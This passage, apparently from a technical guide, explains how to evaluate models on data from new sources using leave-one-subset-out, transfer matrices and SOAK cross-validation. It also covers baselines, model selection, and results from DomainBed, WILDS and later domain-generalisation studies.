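2. Leave out one subset and train a model on the remaining examples from all the others.
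3. Test the model on the left-out subset (OOD) and on the set-aside examples from its training subsets (ID).
4. Repeat until every subset has had its turn.

This scheme simulates what happens when a developer trains a model on all the available data and then applies the model to data from a new source. An ecologist with pictures from seven parks can use the scheme to estimate how well a model will do in an eighth.

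Train-on-one uses as few subsets as possible:

1. Set aside some examples from every subset, as before.
2. Train a model on the remaining examples from a single subset.
3. Test it on the set-aside examples from that subset (ID) and from every other subset (OOD).
4. Enter the scores as one row of the transfer matrix, and repeat for each subset.

The matrix shows which subsets are useful for training and which are hard to predict from the others. It gives little information about how a model trained on all the subsets would perform, because the scheme doesn't include such a model.

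*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) uses both schemes on the same nine collections of medical questions and five collections of general ones. It tests probes, simple classifiers that predict, before a language model writes its answer, whether that answer will be wrong. When a probe is trained on one collection, cross-validation within that collection determines its settings. For a probe trained on several, the paper chooses the settings with the best average validation score across the training collections, counting each equally so that a large one cannot dominate. The left-out collection is not used to choose the settings.

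Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *SOAK*, proposed Same/Other/All cross-validation (SOAK), which keeps the test examples fixed and varies the training data:

1. Divide every subset at random into K folds.
2. Take one fold of one subset as the test set, such as fold 3 of subset B.
3. Train three models, none of which uses fold 3 of any subset. "Same" trains on the rest of B, "Other" on the other subsets, and "All" on both.
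4. Test all three models on the test set.
5. Repeat for every fold of every subset.

Comparing Same with Other shows whether data from other subsets can replace a subset's own data, and comparing Same with All shows whether combining the two helps.

The table gives the costs for S subsets and K folds, assuming that researchers also repeat the first two schemes for every fold.

| Scheme | Trained models | Evaluations | With 7 subsets and 10 folds |
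|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-subset-out | SK | 2SK | 70 models, 140 evaluations |
| Train-on-one, full matrix | SK | S²K | 70 models, 490 evaluations |
| SOAK | 3SK | 3SK | 210 models, 210 evaluations |

Training usually takes far more computation than testing, so the full matrix takes less computation overall than SOAK, even though it needs more than twice as many evaluations.

SOAK's 210 runs need only 150 distinct models, because the training set for All depends on the fold but not on the test subset, so one All model per fold is enough. These 150 include every model that the other two schemes need, since train-on-one uses the Same models and leave-one-subset-out uses the Other models. A researcher who has run SOAK can therefore fill in the whole transfer matrix by running more tests on the models already trained.

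None of the schemes covers every possible training condition. Seven subsets can form 127 combinations, and SOAK trains on 15 of them. Hocking and colleagues leave the search for the best combination to future work.

### An invented transfer matrix

The accuracies in this matrix are invented. They show what a researcher can learn from three subsets.

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
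|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 82% | 90% | 62% |
| C | 70% | 71% | 85% |

The diagonal contains the ID scores, which average 89.0%. The other six cells contain the OOD scores, which average 70.8%. On average, models score 18.2 points lower on subsets they were not trained on.

C is the outlying subset. A model trained on A scores 80% on B but only 60% on C, and a model trained on B scores 82% on A but only 62% on C. A model trained on C gets 85% of the examples in C right, so they are not too difficult to get right.

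Although C is hard to predict from the other subsets, it is about as useful for training as they are. The average OOD score is 70% for the model trained on A, 72% for B and 70.5% for C. The average OOD score by test subset is 76% on A, 75.5% on B and 61% on C.

The matrix is also asymmetric. Training on A and testing on C gives 60%, while training on C and testing on A gives 70%. The Wasserstein distance and MMD cannot capture this difference, because both are the same from A to C as from C to A. Part of the asymmetry arises because C is somewhat harder even for the model trained on it, which is one reason the choice of ID baseline matters.

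A benchmark that used only one of the six possible splits could make the same kind of model look robust or fragile, depending on the split. Training on B and testing on A gives a generalisation gap of 90 − 82 = 8 points, while training on A and testing on C gives a gap of 92 − 60 = 32 points. The other four splits give gaps of 12, 14, 15 and 28 points. None of the six gaps is within 3 points of the average.

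### Transfer in one direction

Real matrices can be even more uneven. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict the next situation in planning puzzles. Each network receives embeddings of text descriptions of the current situation and an action, then ranks 128 candidates for the next situation from most to least likely. The score is the share of cases in which the correct candidate is in the top five, so random guessing would score 3.9%.

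The nine subsets are nine kinds of puzzle. Networks trained and tested on a random split of one kind scored 99.7% on average. Networks trained on one kind and tested on another averaged 6.6% across the 72 pairs, not much better than the 4.2% of an untrained network. By far the highest of these scores was 22.3%, from a network trained on Ferry, in which a boat carries cars, and tested on Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Only four other pairs reached 10%. If Shlomi and colleagues had tested only Ferry and Logistics, they might have concluded that their method transfers some knowledge between kinds of puzzle, but it does so for very few pairs.

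In the opposite direction, training on Logistics and testing on Ferry, the score was only 7.7%. The similarity between the two kinds of puzzle is the same whichever one is used for training, but Ferry has 225,300 examples and Logistics has 46,866, so the amount of training data may explain part of the difference.

Another possible cause is how clearly the classes are separated. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) compares collections of chest X-rays, using models trained on labelled images from one collection and adapted to another without its labels. Transfer worked better from a collection whose healthy and diseased images overlap to one where they are well separated than in reverse. So a collection with well-separated classes is easy to test on but less useful for training. The invented matrix has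 a similar pattern, since C is harder than A for its own model but transfers better to A than A does to C.

The best training subset can also depend on the model. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of AI-written Chinese text and compares two of them across genres. Both transferred best when trained on news and did worst when tested on literature. But when the subsets were texts from different AI systems, GPT's texts were the best training data for one detector and the worst for the other. A transfer matrix therefore depends on both the dataset and the model, so researchers who change the model need to compute a new one.

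The accuracies in *C-HAT-Bench* are probably higher than a user would get. The benchmark uses the best decision threshold (the score above which a detector classifies a text as AI-written) for each cell of the matrix, and finding it requires labelled examples from the test subset. A user with a new kind of text would have to keep the old threshold, which may not suit the new text.

### SOAK on 20 datasets

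Hocking and colleagues applied SOAK to 20 classification datasets with 800 to 2.8 million examples and two to four subsets each. Six of the datasets have subsets from different places or years. Three pair a collection of handwritten digits with another collection of images. The other eleven are standard benchmarks with fixed training and test parts, which they treated as subsets. They used ten folds and a linear model, which was quick to train and reasonably accurate.

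To compare two models on the same test subset, they used a paired t-test. Let d be the difference in test error between the two models on one fold. With K folds:

t = mean of d / (standard deviation of d / √K)

If the error rate for Other is on average 2 points higher than for Same, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across ten folds, then t = 2 / (1.5 / √10) = 4.2. This is significant at the 5% level, since the threshold for ten folds is 2.26.

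The test makes results look somewhat more certain than they are because the training sets overlap, as in any cross-validation. The 49 subsets across the 20 datasets also require 98 comparisons, about five of which would be significant by chance if no subsets differed. The largest differences have p-values far below 0.001, so neither problem casts doubt on them, but a single result with p = 0.04 is weak evidence.

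Researchers can correct for the number of tests. *REVELIO* (2025), a study of models that estimate how demanding a task is for the person doing it, compares training on one subset with training on the full dataset for 42 pairs of subsets. It applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

The next table shows the results for 11 of the 20 datasets. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest difference across the test subsets. Positive numbers mean more errors than Same.

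| Dataset | Subsets | Other minus Same (points) | All minus Same (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits and clothing | 2 collections | 77.5 to 84.7 | 2.6 to 4.6 |
| MNIST digits and turned EMNIST digits | 2 collections | 73.2 to 74.7 | 8.2 to 9.1 |
| MNIST digits and upright EMNIST digits | 2 collections | 36.7 to 38.8 | 3.3 to 5.0 |
| Spoken vowels | Standard training and test parts | 23.5 to 33.9 | 2.0 to 17.7 |
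| Trees in Arizona | 3 regions | 3.3 to 30.6 | 0.4 to 3.4 |
| Burned forest | 4 fires | 2.4 to 20.6 | 0.0 to 6.3 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | Standard training and test parts | 4.1 to 7.3 | 0.0 to 1.8 |
| River bottoms | 4 rivers | 0.5 to 4.6 | 0.5 to 4.4 |
| Autism survey | 2 years | −0.1 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| MNIST | Standard training and test parts | −0.6 to 1.5 | −0.8 to −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard training and test parts | −2.8 to 2.9 | −3.0 to −0.1 |

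The ranges are wide for some datasets. The error rate of a model that detects trees in satellite images was 3.3 points higher in one part of Arizona when it was trained on the other parts, but 30.6 points higher in another. An average over the three regions would hide this difference.

Accuracy is less informative than AUC for the autism survey, because about 97% of the children in it have no autism diagnosis and a model that always predicts "no" is right about 97% of the time. When tested on 2020 data, Same and All both had an accuracy of 97.59%. AUC was 0.9658 for Same and 0.9670 for All, so even by that measure the second year of data added very little.

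### Digits, turned digits and clothing

Hocking and colleagues used the three image pairs to check that SOAK gives sensible results. MNIST and EMNIST both contain handwritten digits, but the EMNIST digits fill more of the frame and are rotated by 90 degrees in the original files. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing. As expected, training on one collection and testing on the other worked best when both contained upright digits, worse when the EMNIST digits were rotated, and worst when one collection contained clothing.

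The digit and clothing collections both number their ten classes from 0 to 9, but label 0 means the digit zero in one and a T-shirt in the other. A model trained on digits can match the clothing labels only by luck, so about 90% of its answers will be wrong however good it is. The clothing result therefore doesn't measure how similar clothes and digits look or how well the model generalises, though the pair is a useful check on the method's extreme case.

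The last column of the table shows how well two subsets can be combined rather than how well one can replace the other, and it ranks the pairs differently. Adding clothing to the training data did less harm than adding turned digits, although clothing was the worse substitute. This is probably because a linear model gives each pixel a fixed weight for each label. Turned digits use much the same pixels as upright ones but need different weights, while clothes often cover other parts of the picture.

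### Standard splits that are not alike

Researchers usually assume that the standard training and test parts of a benchmark come from the same distribution. SOAK supported this for nine of the eleven benchmarks. The exceptions were KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, and a dataset of spoken vowels.

Training set size cannot explain the KMNIST result. The standard KMNIST training part has 60,000 images and the test part has 10,000. For tests on the smaller part, Same was trained on 9,000 images and Other on 54,000. Other still made significantly more errors, so six times as much data did not make up for the difference between the two parts.

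The vowel dataset contains 990 recordings. The standard training set has recordings of four men and four women, and the test set has recordings of four other men and three other women. Testing on the standard split therefore measures OOD performance on new speakers.

In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Hocking and colleagues conclude that the speakers differ too much for one linear model and suggest training a separate model for each speaker. But the comparison between Same and Other does not show that the two groups of speakers differ as groups. There are 66 recordings per speaker on average, so random folds put recordings of the same person in both the training and test data for Same, while Other is tested on speakers who are not in its training data. Any division of the 15 speakers into two groups might give a similar result. The comparison between Same and All is fairer because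 both models are trained on recordings of the test speakers. Adding the second group raised the error on the standard test part by 17.7 points, so the linear model did have trouble fitting both groups at once.

Hocking and colleagues' software can avoid the problem by keeping related examples in the same fold. This also matters for the satellite images of Arizona, where people drew polygons and gave every pixel in a polygon the same label.

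### When pooling subsets helps

Pooling gives a model more data but may also give it conflicting patterns to fit. In ten of the 20 datasets, All made at least as many errors as Same on every subset. In the other ten, it made no more errors than Same on any subset, though some of the differences were too small to be significant.

The comparison is more informative when All does worse than Same. All trains on everything that Same trains on and more, so the added data must have been misleading for that model, whereas All may do better simply because it had more examples.

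Whether pooling helps can also depend on the subset. On KMNIST, pooling raised the error on the small standard test part by 1.8 points but made no significant difference on the large training part. The larger part supplies six sevenths of the pooled data, so it has more influence on what the model learns. Pooling can therefore improve the average score while making a model worse for a small group.

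A more flexible model may benefit from data that harm a simple one. Pooling the two collections of upright digits raised the linear model's error by 3.3 to 5.0 points. Hocking and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a small convolutional network, which recognises the same shape in different parts of an image. The network's error on MNIST was 1.2% after training on MNIST and 7.0% after training on EMNIST. Training on both reduced the error on MNIST below 1.2% (p = 0.017). It also seemed to help slightly on EMNIST, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

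These results apply only to the subsets tested. Hocking and colleagues note that even if pooling the 2019 and 2020 autism surveys helps, adding 2021 may not, because the pattern may change. They recommend running SOAK again when the new data arrive.

### More data or more varied data

Leave-one-subset-out usually gives higher OOD scores than train-on-one. With seven subsets of equal size, it trains on six times as many examples, from six subsets instead of one. The results alone do not show whether the amount or the variety of the data raised the scores.

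The extra data can also hide how much accuracy drops on a new subset. In 2021, *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* applied leave-one-subset-out to 12 collections of faces with seven expressions. Accuracy on the left-out collection averaged 65.6%, which was 10.8 points lower than for models trained and tested within one collection. But the leave-one-subset-out models trained on 11 collections, and more training data generally improved transfer, so the drop might have been larger with equal amounts of data. On two of the 12 collections, the models trained on the other 11 did at least as well as the model trained on the collection itself.

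Subsets of unequal size cause a similar problem. In CIFAR-10, the standard training part is five times as large as the test part. Other's error rate was 2.8 points lower than Same's on the small part and 2.9 points higher on the large part. The two parts are alike, and in both cases the model trained on more data made fewer errors. In a transfer matrix, a large subset may look like the best one to train on merely because it is large.

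Training on all the other subsets can give a worse result than training on just one. On Logistics, Shlomi and colleagues' network scored 15.8% after training on all eight other kinds of puzzle, compared with 22.3% after training on Ferry alone. Ferry may have had too little influence, because it supplies less than 8% of the pooled examples, while two less helpful puzzles, Satellite and Grid, supply about 65%. Across all nine kinds of puzzle, the average score was 9.2% with leave-one-subset-out and 6.6% with train-on-one, but the pooled network beat the best single source on only four.

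That comparison is slightly biased against pooling, because the best single source can be identified only from the test scores, and the highest of eight noisy scores is partly luck. A developer with no labelled examples of Logistics would have had to guess that Ferry was the best source.

### Training sets of equal size

To separate amount from variety, researchers can train models on sets of equal size. *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization* (2025) compares n pictures from one subset with n/3 pictures from each of three subsets. With one more training set, the whole advantage of pooling can be divided in two:

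1. Train on n examples from a single subset. Repeat for each available subset and average the scores.
2. Train on n examples drawn equally from all of these subsets.
3. Train on n examples from each of them.

Switching from training on A or B alone to training on half of each changes only the variety of the training data, and switching from half of each to all of both changes only the amount. Suppose the scores on subset C of the invented matrix are 61% after training on A or B alone, 66% after training on half of each, and 69% after training on all of both. Variety then accounts for 5 of the 8 points gained, and amount for 3.

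Training on more subsets can greatly improve accuracy, even without more pictures. In 2022, *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* compared training on three subsets with training on two in VLCS, PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. It took more pictures from each subset when there were only two, so the total stayed roughly the same. Average accuracy on the left-out subset was 66.5% with three training subsets and 57.4% with two.

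The 2025 study also tried to create variety by altering the style of pictures from a single subset. In some configurations this worked better than using three real subsets. But the results depended on the starting subset and, unlike results with real subsets, did not improve steadily with more pictures. The choice of starting subset may therefore matter more than the number of pictures taken from it.

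The software package for SOAK, *mlr3resampling* (Hocking, 2026), includes a test with equal training sizes. It trains the usual Same, Other and All models, then retrains the two that had more data on random samples the size of the smallest training set. With S subsets and K folds, this raises the number of runs from 3SK to 5SK, or from 210 to 350 for seven subsets and ten folds. If a difference between the models disappears at equal size, the amount of data caused it, and if it remains, the subsets differ in some other way.

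Training subsets can differ even when the pattern to learn is the same. Suppose two hospitals follow the same rules for diagnosis, but one records its diagnoses carelessly. A model trained on that hospital's data will do worse than one trained on the other's, even with the same number of patients.

The smallest of Shlomi and colleagues' subsets has 13,256 examples and the largest has 1,248,696, so making them equal in size would discard about 99% of the largest. The resulting scores would be fair for comparing subsets but would greatly underestimate the performance of a model trained on all the data. A benchmark with such unequal subsets should report results at both the equalized and full sizes.

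Even subsets with the same number of examples can differ in how much information they contain. Ten thousand pixels from 20 polygons contain far less information than the same number from 2,000 polygons. When examples come in groups, researchers should match the number of groups as well.

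## Baselines, tuning and averages

A model trained on subset A of the invented matrix scores 92% on new examples from A and 60% on C. This 32-point drop may come partly from the shift and partly from C being harder for any model. To separate the two effects, researchers need a baseline, which is the score on C of a model trained on C.

### Difficulty and shift

The model trained on A scores 92% on A and 60% on C, a drop of 32 points. The model trained on C scores 85% on C, so C is 7 points harder than A. The other 25 points of the drop come from training on A instead of C.

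Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the full 32 points the source drop and the 25 points the target drop:

Source drop = target drop + difference in difficulty

92 − 60 = (85 − 60) + (92 − 85)

A target drop can occur even when the score goes up. Suppose a model trained on a hard subset scores 70% there and 75% on an easier one. Its score rose, but a model trained on the easier subset might have scored 90% on it.

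Calderon and colleagues measured both drops on seven language tasks, such as summarising forum posts and judging the sentiment of reviews. Each task had five or six subsets with equal amounts of training data. For the fine-tuned models they tested in 2023, differences in difficulty accounted for 75% to 96% of the variance in source drops on five of the seven tasks, but at most 60% of the variance in target drops on any task. Part of this contrast arises because the source drop includes the difference in difficulty by definition. Even so, a large source drop is weak evidence that a model is fragile if nobody has checked how hard the new subset is.

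The target drop depends on the quality of the test subset's own training data. If C is small or carelessly labelled, the model trained on C will also score badly, and the shift will seem less harmful than it is.

### The baselines in WILDS

Koh and colleagues distinguish several ways of measuring the ID score for a fixed split. Three of them matter most here:

| Baseline | Model trains on | ID test uses | Data needed |
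|---|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Training subsets | New examples from the training subsets | A few examples set aside from the training subsets |
| Test-to-test | Test subsets | Other examples from the test subsets | As many labelled examples from the test subsets as the normal training set contains |
| Mixed-to-test | Both | Test subsets | Enough labelled examples from the test subsets to use some for training |

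Train-to-train requires the least training, because one model provides both the ID and the OOD score, but it measures the source drop. The other two baselines keep the test data fixed, so they measure a target drop. Koh and colleagues did not use test-to-test for any WILDS dataset because the test subsets were too small. They accept train-to-train when a dataset has many subsets that are randomly assigned to training or test, as with the wildlife cameras, because the training and test subsets should then be about equally hard.

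The choice of baseline makes a large difference for GlobalWheat, where models find wheat heads in photographs of fields. In the 2021 results, a model trained on European fields was 77.1% accurate on new pictures from the same European sessions and 51.2% accurate on fields in North America and Australia, a train-to-train gap of 25.9 points.

For the mixed-to-test baseline, Koh and colleagues put half of the pictures from each test session into the training set in place of European ones. On the remaining half, the mixed model scored 63.3% and the European model 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points. About half of the original gap therefore came from harder pictures. The shift may account for somewhat more than 13.7 points, because the mixed model had to fit both groups of fields and a model trained only on the test regions might have done better.

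The gap also varied between sessions, from 1.2 points at a Canadian site to 31.0 in one of two sessions in Arizona. The Arizona pictures have strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves, and even the mixed model scored only 48.9% and 34.7% on the two sessions. On four sessions in Kansas, the mixed model scored 68% to 74% and the European model about 20 to 24 points less. European pictures were poor preparation for the Kansas pictures, which were not especially hard.

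### Why difficulty cancels over a full rotation

With a complete transfer matrix, researchers can compute both drops for every pair of subsets. These are the values for the invented matrix, in percentage points:

| Trained on | Tested on | Source drop | Target drop | Difference in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| A | C | 32 | 25 | 7 |
| B | A | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| B | C | 28 | 23 | 5 |
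| C | A | 15 | 22 | −7 |
| C | B | 14 | 19 | −5 |
| Average | | 18.2 | 18.2 | 0 |

The two averages are equal because every pair occurs in both directions. C is 7 points harder than A, which adds 7 points to the source drop from A to C and takes 7 points off the source drop from C to A. Calderon and colleagues point out that the averages are equal whenever every subset serves as both training and test data. This doesn't depend on how the model works or what the subsets contain.

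This cancellation occurs only in the overall average. The average gap by training row is 22 points for A, 18 for B and 14.5 for C. By test column, it is 16 for A, 14.5 for B and 24 for C. C therefore has the smallest gap as a training subset and the largest as a test subset, although both sets of averages have a mean of 18.2. The cancellation is lost if a benchmark tests only some of the pairs, or only transfer to an unusually hard subset.

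In leave-one-subset-out evaluation, differences in difficulty between subsets approximately cancel if each subset is left out once and the training subsets count equally in the ID score. They do not cancel exactly because leaving out a subset can change the model's scores on the others.

An average can also hide large differences in difficulty. One model that Calderon and colleagues trained to write questions about a passage had an average drop of 0.00 points. Its largest source drop was 4.43 points, but its largest target drop was 0.80. The model did worse on some subsets mainly because their questions were harder to write.

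### Choosing a model without seeing the test subset

Both the ID and the OOD score depend on model selection. After a random split, the validation data resemble the test data, so the best model on one is usually close to the best on the other. In a partitioned benchmark, the only validation data that resemble the test data come from the subset the researchers are trying to withhold. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules for selecting a model in this situation.

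In validation on the training subsets, researchers set aside part of each subset and choose the model with the highest accuracy on those examples. This rule assumes that test examples will resemble training examples. If all the training shops sell oranges in red nets, a model that relies on the nets will do well in validation and may be chosen. Under both this rule and the next, information from the test subset can still leak into the choice indirectly. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, warn that researchers may already have narrowed the range of hyperparameters after looking at test results.

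Leave-one-subset-out validation repeats the rotation inside the training data. If sketches are the test subset of PACS, researchers train on two of the other three styles (photos, paintings and cartoons) and validate on the third, until each has been the validation subset once. They choose the hyperparameters with the best average validation score and retrain on all three styles. This assumes that the test subset differs from the training subsets much as they differ from one another. It also requires three extra models for each hyperparameter setting, each trained on one fewer style than the final model. Every subset is test data in one run and training data in the others, so test data can leak into the choice of hyperparameters if researchers choose one setting for the whole rotation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz avoid this by choosing hyperparameters separately for each test subset.

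The last rule, which they call the oracle, validates on examples from the test subset itself. This leak is deliberate, and they limit it by checking each hyperparameter setting only once, after the final training step. They do not consider the oracle a valid way to compare methods, but use it to show how much a better selection rule could improve results.

Another option is to reserve some subsets only for validation, as Koh and colleagues do. In Camelyon17, for example, they train models on data from three hospitals, choose a model using data from a fourth and test it on data from a fifth. This approach needs more subsets, and the validation hospital may not resemble the test hospital.

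A theoretical argument also supports validating on left-out subsets. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) note that a score on new examples from familiar subsets overestimates performance on new subsets, while a score on left-out subsets doesn't have this bias. They infer that a model meant for new subsets should be simpler than one meant for familiar ones. They found support for this on DomainBed's datasets using linear models, whose settings they could search thoroughly.

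### ERM and thirteen alternatives

In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used these rules to compare ERM with 13 training methods designed for OOD data. They tested each method on DomainBed's seven image collections, leaving out one subset at a time:

1. For each method and test subset, draw 20 random hyperparameter settings.
2. Train a model with each setting, using 80% of the data from each training subset.
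3. Choose one of the 20 models by each of the three rules, and test it on the left-out subset.
4. Repeat the whole study three times with new random choices.

This required training 58,000 models. CORAL, which penalises differences between the training subsets in the means and correlations of the network's features, had the highest average under every rule.

| Selection rule | ERM | CORAL | Difference |
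|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on training subsets | 66.6% | 67.5% | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-subset-out validation | 63.2% | 65.0% | 1.8 |
| Limited access to the test subset | 68.7% | 69.2% | 0.5 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat well-tuned ERM by more than one point on average, but in their own results CORAL beat it by 1.8 points under leave-one-subset-out validation. No method's advantage over ERM was statistically significant.

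The selection rule mattered more than the training method. ERM's average changed by 5.5 points between rules, with Colored MNIST alone accounting for about 3 of them. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average by nearly 4 points. Many earlier papers had used the smaller network, so some of ERM's lead over their published results came from using the larger one.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. With access to the test subset, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) scored higher than ERM on Colored MNIST (67.7% against 57.8%) but lower on DomainNet (28.0% against 41.3%). IRM trains a model to use features that predict the label in the same way in every training subset, which suits Colored MNIST because the link between colour and label changes there. A developer who expects that kind of shift would learn little from an average over seven datasets.

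Koh and colleagues found a similar result on WILDS in 2021. CORAL, IRM and a method called Group DRO generally did no better than ERM, and sometimes did much worse. The exception was CivilComments, where Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. Group DRO trains a model to reduce its error on the group where it does worst, so it was optimising what the test measured.

### Objections to the protocol

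Yu and colleagues object that DomainBed uses networks pretrained to classify labelled ImageNet pictures. To see how much of the performance came from this pretraining, they compared ordinary fine-tuning with training only the last layer, which keeps the features learned from ImageNet fixed.

On Office-Home, training only the last layer gave an average accuracy of 67.9% on the left-out subsets, compared with 65.5% for fine-tuning the whole network. On sketches from PACS, which look less like ImageNet pictures, training only the last layer gave 45.9%, compared with 77.1% for fine-tuning the whole network. Yu and colleagues conclude that on some subsets the benchmark mainly measures how well a method preserves what the network learned in pretraining.

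They discuss another possible explanation for the Office-Home result, which is that fine-tuning can damage good features. In that case, a fixed network would do better even if its pretraining data contained nothing like the test subset.

They propose two changes:

- Start from random weights or from self-supervised pretraining, which uses pictures without their labels. With one such network, fine-tuning scored 57.3% on Office-Home and training only the last layer 43.4%.
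- Test each trained model on several subsets at once, because it is harder to choose hyperparameters that happen to suit all of them. On one part of DomainNet, choosing by test accuracy raised the score by 0.82 points with one test subset and 0.53 with three. On two parts of NICO++, a larger version of NICO, using three test subsets reduced the advantage by 42% and 79%.

Self-supervised pretraining does not remove contamination, since the network has still seen a million ordinary photographs.

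Yu and colleagues then compared ten methods on five datasets under the old and new protocols. The table gives average accuracy, with each method's rank among the ten in brackets:

| Method | Labelled pretraining, ResNet-50 | Self-supervised, ResNet-50 | Self-supervised, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9% (1) | 69.0% (1) | 73.8% (1) |
| CORAL | 70.9% (2) | 67.8% (3) | 71.9% (3) |
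| Fishr | 70.2% (3) | 65.4% (8) | 71.8% (6) |
| SagNet | 70.2% (4) | 65.2% (9) | 71.2% (9) |
| ERM | 69.6% (6) | 65.7% (6) | 71.8% (5) |
| RSC | 69.0% (7) | 67.9% (2) | 72.0% (2) |

The ranks make the changes look larger than they are. With the vision transformer, the methods in second to sixth place are within 0.2 points of one another. The change is clearer for the self-supervised ResNet-50, where RSC goes from 0.6 points behind ERM to 2.2 points ahead.

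SWAD came first every time, beating ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points. It averages the network's weights over many training steps and does not use the subset labels, so its success suggests that training on pooled data can be improved, not that comparing the training subsets helps.

### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues improved the pooled baseline further in *ERM++* (2023). They trained for longer, averaged the network's weights, started from a better pretrained network and, after choosing the training length, retrained with the validation data included. In the paper's December 2024 version, these changes raised ERM's average on five DomainBed collections from 64.2% to 68.9%. The best specialised combination they listed reached 68.1%, but it started from an older pretrained network.

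Other methods add less to a stronger baseline. MIRO, which keeps a network's features close to those it learned in pretraining, improved the old ERM by 1.7 points but ERM++ by only 0.5.

Published advantages can also shrink when someone reruns both methods. On Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife pictures, IB-ERM had a published accuracy of 56.4%, against 46.1% for ERM. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran both and obtained 50.3% for IB-ERM and 49.0% for ERM, reducing the advantage from 10.3 points to 1.3.

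Other comparisons from 2026 are mixed. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that no alternative training objective significantly beat ERM in either of its two kinds of test. In one of them, ERM++ had the largest average advantage, 0.8 points, but this was not significant.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared ERM with eight specialised methods for combining several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements. This fits their results on sentiment analysis, where the best method beat ERM by 1.0 points, but not their results on faults in electric motors, where a method called MOOSA scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%.

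Dong and colleagues' other main conclusion, that no method wins consistently, fits their results better. MBCD was the best method for recognising actions in kitchen videos from picture and sound, 5.1 points ahead of ERM, but it came last on the motor faults. They also trained a network on data from each test subset, which works as a test-to-test baseline. This baseline scored 99.9% on the motor faults, so the other methods' low scores there come almost entirely from the shift rather than the difficulty of the task.

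*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for its own method. The method divides part of the network into several "experts" and aligns the features of only those training subsets that use the same expert. It averaged 66.2% on four DomainBed collections, against 61.9% for ERM with the same underlying network. On PACS it scored 90.9%, compared with 86.2% for plain ERM and 89.1% for a network with experts but no alignment. The architecture thus accounts for 2.9 of the 4.7 points gained, and the alignment objective for 1.8. Training took 12 times as long as it did for ERM with a ResNet-50.

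Theory also gives a reason to expect exceptions. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a pooled model is provably not the best choice when the same input has different correct labels in different subsets and the model could use information about where each example came from. For example, if two shops use different names for the same fruit, a model needs information about which shop each picture comes from to label both shops' pictures correctly.

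As of late 2026, well-tuned ERM therefore remains a strong default, although the 2021 finding that no method beat it by more than one point no longer holds. A new method should still have to beat ERM with the same network, the same pretraining and the same amount of tuning.

### Mean, worst subset and full table

The mean is the usual summary of a rotation, but very different models can have similar means. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a model that has an error of 30% on every subset with one that has no errors on half of the subsets and an error of 50% on the rest. ERM would choose the second model because its mean error is lower, at 25%. The first may be the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know which subset the users will come from.

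A worst-subset score distinguishes between them. In the CivilComments results of 2021, accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst group.

This score mixes difficulty with shift, which is why Koh and colleagues use the mean for GlobalWheat, where some sessions are harder for any model. It is also sensitive to noise. In the mixed-to-test comparison, some wheat sessions had only seven or eight test pictures, and in one of them the OOD accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points between training runs. The lowest of many noisy scores is likely to be low partly by bad luck, and adding more subsets can lower the minimum but not raise it.

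When there are many small subsets, a low percentile of accuracy is more stable than the minimum. For Amazon reviews, Koh and colleagues report the 10th-percentile reviewer's accuracy, which was 53.8% in 2021, against an average of 71.9%.

The average score also depends on how the subsets are weighted. The test sessions in GlobalWheat have between 14 and 200 images, so an average over images would mostly reflect a few large sessions. Koh and colleagues average within each session, then weight all sessions equally. Someone who knows how often each kind of field will occur in deployment should weight the sessions accordingly.

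The full table avoids these choices and lets readers compute any summary they need. For the invented matrix, only the table shows that C is a problem as a test subset but not as a training subset. A table for seven subsets has 49 cells and fits on a page, but with thousands of reviewers, a plot of all the scores is more practical.

### Scores that share models and data

The 42 OOD scores in a seven-by-seven matrix amount to fewer than 42 independent measurements, because they come from only seven trained models and seven test sets. If one model trains badly, all six OOD scores in its row are low, and if one test subset is hard, all six in its column are low. In leave-one-subset-out, any two training sets share five of their six subsets, so the models tend to make the same mistakes.

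An ordinary t-test treats the scores as independent. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent scores. If the scores in each column rise and fall together, the matrix contains closer to 7 independent scores than 42, and the correct standard error is about √6, or 2.4, times the t-test's estimate. Correcting for this would reduce a t-value of 3 to about 1.2.

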